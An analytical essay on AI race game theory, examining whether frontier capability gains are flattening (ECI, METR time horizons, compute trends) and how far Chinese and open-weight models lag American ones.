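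If a firm's models become visible only when it deploys them, it can race in secret. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close, because both have the same top speed. In this example, pacing holds with a deployment lag of up to 0.61 periods if the hazard is a constant 0.9, but only up to 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6. The units are arbitrary, but the lag must be about seven times shorter when the danger is moderate. Pacing holds at any lag if the hazard is 1 or more, and never holds if it is below 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

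### Four worlds for two states

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two states competing to build superintelligence. In their model, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. A state that pauses can still win, but its chance is only 18% against an equally capable state that races. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C. The winner's advantage over the loser, W, is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0.7 if the loser gets 0.3.

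Four "strategic worlds" follow from these choices. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the formulas give these ranges for C:

| World | Stable outcome | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 0.81 |
| Trust | Both race, or both pause | 1.59 to 8.86 | 0.81 to 5.91 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 5.91 |
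| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | Does not occur |

Cutting the winner's advantage by 30% roughly halves how bad a catastrophe has to be before the states can agree to pause. If C, the harm from a catastrophe, is 1, two evenly matched states must race when the winner takes everything, but can agree to pause when the loser keeps 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues counted a disaster as no worse than the victory of the most hated rival, which amounts to setting C at 0, and two evenly matched states then always race.

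Subversion requires one state to be well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same effort. Once C passes 1.35, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and it keeps racing until C reaches 3.56.

The answer depends on the value of C that governments believe. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes to argue that the perceived cost is rising. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether any government puts C above or below 1.59. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

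### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that no catastrophe is bad enough to stop a race. In the paper's model, two states are about to deploy AGI. Deploying costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first state to deploy gets V − S and the other gets S. If it isn't, both lose D.

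leader's payoff = (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

follower's payoff = S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)·D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever V is more than I/((1 − 2S)·π).

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the winner takes everything and a catastrophe costs each state 1,000. A state then deploys if the prize exceeds 12.5, but it expects a net loss unless the prize exceeds 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe costs 10,000, a state still deploys above 12.5 but expects a net loss unless the prize exceeds 2,512.5, so a worse catastrophe only widens the region.

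Distrust strengthens the incentive to race. Suppose each state thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. Each then believes that deploying first would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 when D is 1,000. That exceeds the cost of 10, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The states that worry most about catastrophe and trust their rivals' precautions least therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

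Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace as long as the other side refrains too, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more cautious. In the AGI race Tan describes, a state that holds back only lets its rival deploy.

### Does holding back make anyone safer?

The two small tables at the start show where the disagreement lies. In the trust game, if B is going to race, A gets −1 by racing and −5 by pausing. The cost of 6 is in both payoffs, so it cancels, exactly as in Tan's equations. If B would pause, A avoids the 6 by pausing and it doesn't cancel. Tan considers only a rival that will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with an equally safe system. The other models leave open some way for one side's restraint to lower the total risk:

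| Model | What happens to the danger if one side holds back | Does a worse danger discourage racing? |
|---|---|---|
| *Racing to Ruin* | It ends once the rival has noticed and stopped too | Yes |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | It stays low if the rival also slows to the pace of safety research | Yes |
| Roussel and colleagues | It falls from 15% to about 12%, because the careful state may still win | Yes, above a threshold |
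| Tan | It stays the same | No |

Tan defends the assumption by pointing to timing. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan summarizes, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first-mover advantage. That model covers a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default.

How much a shared risk of catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting probably depends on how far ahead the leader is. A leader two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend a year on safety research and stay in front, but a leader two weeks ahead can wait only two weeks before the rival catches up. Tan makes a similar exception, expecting a leader to put safety first if it can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. Convergence among leading developers therefore brings the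 world closer to the case in which catastrophe cancels out.

Stopping may also not end the danger. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the risk that a technology has created persists after the firms stop scaling. Rapid growth in the risk can then make them stop, but a uniformly higher risk prolongs the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.05, they would never stop.

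Gan falls between these positions. Every AI company adds to a common danger but considers only the damage to its own stake. If one company slows down, the total risk falls, but its rivals respond by slowing down only partly. Gan's example covers the period from AI that automates the programming side of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the contrast is only as reliable as that scenario.

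### What flattening does in each model

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, diminishing returns can make the race more dangerous. The maximum capability μ measures how much skill and resources matter compared with skimping on safety. If extra compute adds less but skipping safety tests still saves as much time, μ falls. With two well-informed teams at the highest enmity, a fall in μ from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. If diminishing returns also make a rival's victory less frightening, enmity falls too, which tends to lower the risk.

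In *Racing to Ruin*, diminishing returns restrain the firms only if they cut the profit from scaling by more than they cut the danger. The example with a weaker reward for being ahead fits a slowdown in which each step of scaling brings less advantage but is as dangerous as before. The furthest point the frontier can reach then falls from 19 to 9. But weaker models may also be less dangerous. If the hazard rate halves along with the reward, the limit returns to 19, with a 38% chance of disaster on the way. If the slowdown just spreads the same steps over more years, the yearly gain and the yearly hazard fall together, and the firms stop at the same level of technology, but later.

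Calendar time does matter in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because safety research advances at a rate that doesn't depend on the firms' speed. If the firms' top speed falls by a quarter while safety advances as before, the cutoffs in the example halve from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.9, which had allowed both racing and pacing, now rules out permanent racing, so here flattening has the effect that opponents of racing hope for.

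For Roussel and colleagues' two states, flattening could reduce the winner's advantage, if a less capable system would give the winner less power over the loser. It could also narrow the gap between the states. Moving from the lopsided contest, in which the leader wins 88% of the time, to an even one lowers the cost above which both would agree to pause from 3.56 to 1.59. It also slightly widens the range in which both must race, from costs below 1.35 to costs below 1.59, because the leader no longer feels safe enough to pause alone.

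Gan assumes diminishing returns, with four times the research compute only doubling the pace of progress. Partial restraint therefore causes little delay. A company that halves the share of its compute going to research finishes in 22 months instead of 18. Gan's formula implies that to delay the finish to 69 months, companies would have to cut research from half of their compute to less than a thousandth, partly because their total compute keeps doubling every six months.

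In Tan's model, flattening has little effect. If it doubles the cost of deployment from 10 to 20, the prize needed to trigger deployment rises from 12.5 to 25, still far below the 275 at which deployment would then make sense. Letting the loser have a quarter of the prize, perhaps because the technology spreads, has the same small effect. Even if the loser gets 45%, the trigger is only 125. Only a nearly equal split removes the suicide region.

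## Are gains at the frontier actually flattening?

Flattening can change the incentive to race only if it is happening. People have reported a slowdown since 2024, so we can now check those reports against two years of data.

### The GPT-4.5 episode

In late 2024, news reports said that larger pretraining runs were yielding smaller gains than their developers had hoped. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Sutskever's remark that traditional scaling had plateaued and Andreessen's remark about a ceiling are both from that period.

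OpenAI's next big model seemed to prove them right. GPT-4.5 came out on February 27, 2025. It was the largest model OpenAI had released, and developers paid 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, yet it trailed o1, an OpenAI model that was ten weeks older. These are the scores on the combined index that Epoch AI publishes, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | ECI |
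|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 137.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147.1 |

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and its developer trains it to do so by reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5 scored higher than any earlier non-reasoning model. Epoch AI later fitted a trend line through the best non-reasoning models, which rises six points a year, and GPT-4.5 was two points above it. It was therefore a slightly larger step than usual for a model of this type. It disappointed people because o1 was already five points ahead, which is about ten months of progress at that rate.

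Six weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI matched its score with GPT-4.1, a far cheaper model, so size alone had improved performance less than GPT-4.5's price implied. But the people who inferred that the frontier would stall had considered only one way of using compute to make models more capable, just as companies were finding another.

Companies didn't give up on pretraining either. On its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 model, OpenAI credits large investments in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining could produce no further gains.

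### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Trend lines fitted to past scores can support many different conclusions. The most careful check is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covers four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

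Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the scores of the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The best curve was the one whose predictions had the smallest errors.

Three of the four measures had sped up. The curve that did best across them was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a one-time jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Most of the eight curves allow only steady or accelerating growth, so the test was better suited to finding a speed-up than a slowdown. The two-line curve, however, could also have shown a slowdown, because it allowed a flatter line for reasoning models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as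 well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not say whether progress is now steady at a faster rate or still speeding up.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its data best, showing neither acceleration nor slowdown. Only about a year of that data predates reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. Epoch AI also warned that the three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

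The ECI's pace of 14 points a year for reasoning models comes from Epoch AI's later update, which has data to September 1, 2026. That pace has barely changed. The record rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is about 15 points a year in both periods.

By mid-August no model had beaten Fable 5, and the record was two points under the trend line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The trend line, if extended, passes 165 in late August and 167 in mid-October, so the new record was on or close to it. The comparison is rough because scores on the index shift by a point or so as Epoch AI updates it. Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

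A year-long plateau would be obvious in the index, but a modest slowdown that began this autumn would not. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has risen even faster. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It applies to tasks like the ones in the set, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of all five-hour jobs. It also doesn't mean that the model works for five hours.

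In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best model's time horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. She estimates that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which is somewhat more than threefold annual growth. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold annual growth. The figures probably differ because growth sped up after 2023.

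The measure is weak at its upper end, which is now the part that matters. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set has few very long tasks, the time people would need for them was often a guess, and the newest models can already do most of the set. METR (2026) acknowledged these problems when it released version 1.1 in January. If a model passes nearly everything, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of results.

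Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found a problem with METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian re-estimated the relation from 228 tasks and 26 models and found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a model's time horizon can grow from three minutes to 30 with much less new ability than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, where every recent frontier model's time horizon falls, the relation is close to the one METR assumed. The correction therefore reduces the gains of 2023 and 2024 more than those since, which weakens the case that progress is flattening.

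The growth rate is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. An error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, since an error that multiplies all the horizons alike leaves their growth unchanged. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, so the estimates would understate progress.

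*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's update of November 20, 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that called for judgment.

### Fast gains on new tests, and forecasts that fell short

Frontier models now go from very low to high scores on new benchmarks within months. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup by September. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November, according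 to ARC Prize, as quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% when OpenAI ran it in software adapted to its models. That software accounts for the 37-point difference between the model's two scores. Part of the rise on agent benchmarks therefore comes from engineering around the model, which rivals may find easier to copy than the model itself. That engineering still improves what the whole system can do.

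In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, scoring professional superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
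| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

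Progress can beat a forecast and still be slowing if the forecast was too low. Todd's explanation of his errors is more informative. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the old one, so he often forecast a point halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so a forecast of flattening would have been further off than his.

Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result fits his view, though he also lists where he was too bullish. His median forecast for frontier companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, looks too high. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

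### Computing power is growing more slowly

Growth in the inputs to AI has slowed, even though capability gains have not. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It saw hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

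If ability follows the logarithm of effective compute, we can calculate how slower compute growth should affect progress. Suppose better algorithms make compute go three times as far each year, the estimate Ord uses. Effective compute would then grow 18-fold a year at the 2023 pace and 7.5-fold at the present one, so yearly progress would fall by about 30%. Without better algorithms, it would fall by about half. A 30% drop would slow the ECI's rise from 14 points a year to about 10, which is still faster than it rose before reasoning models.

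Nothing like this has happened so far. The index sped up while chip sales slowed down, partly because reasoning models were a new method and partly because global chip sales are a poor proxy for what the leading companies use. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or a bit more than threefold a year. Reasoning models and agents also need compute when they run, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute overall.

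Frontier training runs can't outgrow the chip supply forever. If the computing power they use grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, each run's share of all new computing power doubles every year. A share of 2% would reach 32% in four years. Money may run short before chips do. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

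A slowdown from this cause is plausible within a few years, but it would leave a bigger spender's lead in ability mostly unchanged, so the spender would have much the same reason to race.

### The best case for flattening today

One argument that gains are flattening is that they are getting more expensive. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, and it is growing fourfold a year. At that pace, the last 14 points on the ECI came with about $30 billion of extra yearly spending, and the next 14 would come with about $120 billion, raising the cost of a point from about $2 billion to almost $9 billion. These figures overstate the trend, because much of the money goes to serving customers. But a company would still need rapidly growing revenue to sustain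 this spending.

The benefits of better models may be narrowing too. Mowshowitz writes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Their benchmark deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and quantitative trading, where they expect frontier models to matter most. On this view, better models remain valuable, but in fewer and fewer fields, including some that governments care about most, such as cybersecurity.

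Falling prices weaken the argument from cost. Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1, and the new model runs up to 30% faster. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. It is getting more expensive to reach a new level first, even as older levels get cheaper to reach, and this hurts the leader's profits more than it slows progress at the frontier.

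Ord has a more technical reason to expect a slowdown. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it use three times as much compute to answer. He argues that this poor return went unnoticed because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses one. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. The first increase adds little and the second less than doubles the total, but each later one multiplies it by more than five. On this account, the fast trend since 2024 is a one-time gain that ends once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute.

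The arithmetic is sound, and it fits Ord's forecast that an appreciable slowdown will come in 2027 or later. The ECI shows no slowdown so far, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is running at about twice its historical rate. Neither fact refutes Ord, because a slowdown expected in 2027 or later should not be visible in 2026.

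The best current evidence for flattening is the gap in AI's performance between kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a wise choice. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that this did not surprise him. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay he wrote with Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan the same month, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

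Epoch AI found something similar when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. A later round included their successors, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks overstate models' abilities because benchmark makers often limit them to work that is easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train models for the test.

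A gap between two kinds of work does not show that progress is flattening in either. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural design, at least as well as a paid professional. Human judges decide, so the index covers work that a program can't grade. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index began and that Fable 5 manages 15.8%, which is still low but more than six times as high. Better software around the models contributed to the gain. Kapoor and his co-authors also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

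### Which meaning of "diminishing returns" the evidence supports

| Meaning | Verdict as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prediction error falls ever more slowly per unit of compute | Supported. It has been true since at least 2020, and GPT-4.5 made it expensive to ignore. |
| Benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of compute | Roughly supported. The ECI climbs in a straight line while compute multiplies, but the line became steeper when the training method changed. |
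| Frontier progress per year is slowing | Contradicted in mathematics and programming. In open-ended work, levels are low, but the little data on trends points upward. |
| Each extra unit of capability is worth less | Supported for everyday uses, where cheaper models already suffice. Unsettled for the hardest technical work. |
| The gap between leader and follower is shrinking | Undecided by these trends, which follow the best model and not its rivals. |

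Diminishing returns would put a decisive capability out of reach only if progress per year were slowing, and that version of the claim has the least support. Opponents of racing can still argue that the next step costs too much, or that it would benefit too few users to repay the expense. Both arguments are about whether the gain exceeds the cost, and an actor that expects a prize for reaching a capability threshold can accept them and race anyway. An argument that a leader's gain won't last has to be based on how fast others catch up.

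## How quickly do rivals catch up?

Since 2023, every model to lead the ECI has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months over that period, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Another Epoch AI estimate, which compares open-weight models with closed ones, puts the lag since January 2026 at four months and the average gap at eight points. The two comparisons overlap because most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese.

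A model's gap to the frontier can grow while its lag stays the same. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass that score, five months earlier, so K2.6 had a lag of five months and a gap of about six points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to almost eight points but left the lag at five months.

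At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes about seven months, not four. But the frontier barely rose between August and November 2025, then gained about nine points in five months. In the spring, open-weight models trailed the frontier models from the start of that burst by only a few months, but scored far below those from the end. The value of a lead depends on its size in points, so even a short lag can be worth a lot to the leader during a burst of progress.

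American companies are much closer to one another. In September, Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 two points behind GPT-6 Astra, which is less than two months of progress, and GPT-5.6 Sol four points behind Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic took the record in November, when Fable 5.2 scored 174 against a revised 169 for Astra.

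### Tests that the developer hasn't seen

Developers' own figures tend to make their lags look short. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported that the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested V4 Pro and found it about level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

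CAISI used item response theory, the kind of exam-scoring method that also underlies the ECI. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every 400 points of additional ability multiply its odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

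Two of the benchmarks use questions that are not public, so developers can't train on them. One is a private set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In the other, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 46% on the puzzles and 44% on PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 78%. On three public mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored within three points of GPT-5.5.

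That contrast doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained its model for the public tests. The contests are too easy to distinguish between strong models, since even the small GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 90% on all three. V4 Pro also scored only 32% against 71% on a hard set of hacking challenges, a benchmark DeepSeek had not included in its report. Much of the difference between two months and eight probably comes from each side's choice of tests. CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the race, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

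CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. It was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were at most two months old, but CAISI found that it scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured only hacking ability. It matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well and subtracted the release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and V4 Pro was five. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. The institute's tests of 2025 models had found lags of six to ten months.

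AISI cautioned that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later estimate suggests that they hadn't by late summer. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is the frontier of early 2026, before the jumps.

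### Kimi K3: level with the leaders, or months behind?

Kimi K3, the Moonshot model whose leaderboard win alarmed Sacks in July 2026, had a different lag on almost every measure. The results below come from scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Measure | Kimi K3's result |
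|---|---|
| WebDev Arena (making appealing web pages) | First, ahead of Claude Fable 5 |
| Moonshot's own selection of 35 benchmarks | Beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 |
| Artificial Analysis index (mostly agent tasks and short coding problems) | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| ECI (preliminary estimate) | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old |
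| ExploitBench (turning a known flaw into an attack) | Full code execution on 0 of 41 tasks, against an average of 20 for the best US models |
| Simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best US models |

ExploitBench gives a model a flaw to exploit in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The model can earn partial credit, for example by making the program crash, but the most serious outcome is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 earned 32% of the available credit and never achieved full code execution. In the network attack, it completed one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed six or seven. So K3 has some of the ability but can't use it reliably. The simulated network also had no defenders, so even the successful run doesn't show that K3 could break into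 a well-protected company.

Scaling01 attributes the favorable results to what the tests cover. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 cover vision or agent work and none cover cyber, biology or chemistry. Scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general capability.

K3 weakens the commercial case for racing more than the military one. Most of the gap value in the decision rule comes from customers, and K3's lag was shortest in their everyday work. A company that wants web pages, for example, can treat K3 as the equal of the best American models. The other kind of reward is a threshold prize, and a military one would depend on skills such as hacking, where K3 was much further behind.

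K3 also didn't stay near the top for long. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in July but ninth by mid-September, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models.

### Why a 3% gap can mean several months

Some of the best-known estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 10% to 15% on average over the year to May 2026. Its estimate was 9% for May and 6% for June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same article cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found a gap of 2.7% in March and called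 it "effectively closed".

A percentage gap in test scores has no fixed meaning, because zero on a test isn't zero ability, so these gaps may not be smaller than a lag of seven months. On the ECI, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, so GPT-4 is only 21% behind after three years of rapid progress. On that scale, a 3% gap is about five points, or four months of progress at the current pace, and a 6% gap is about eight months. Stanford and Bloomberg used other tests, so this example doesn't convert their figures into months, but it illustrates how a small percentage gap can represent months of progress.

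Measuring the gap in months can also mislead. At the pace before reasoning models, an eight-point gap on the ECI would have equaled 16 months. When the frontier speeds up, the same gap equals fewer months, so a follower that stays eight points behind will appear to be catching up.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, avoids some of these problems by measuring how long open-weight models took to match a fixed target. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading company pulled ahead with a new method and others worked out how to copy it. Open-weight models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. That is only three data points, on benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose partly by taste. The leader also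 keeps improving while followers work to match its first model, so this catch-up time can shrink while the current gap stays open.

Estimates from the autumn of 2026 disagree about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. Bloomberg's 3% is a record low, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the lag had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Ahmed (2026) reported on November 27, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, a still-maturing domestic chip industry and a crackdown on distillation.

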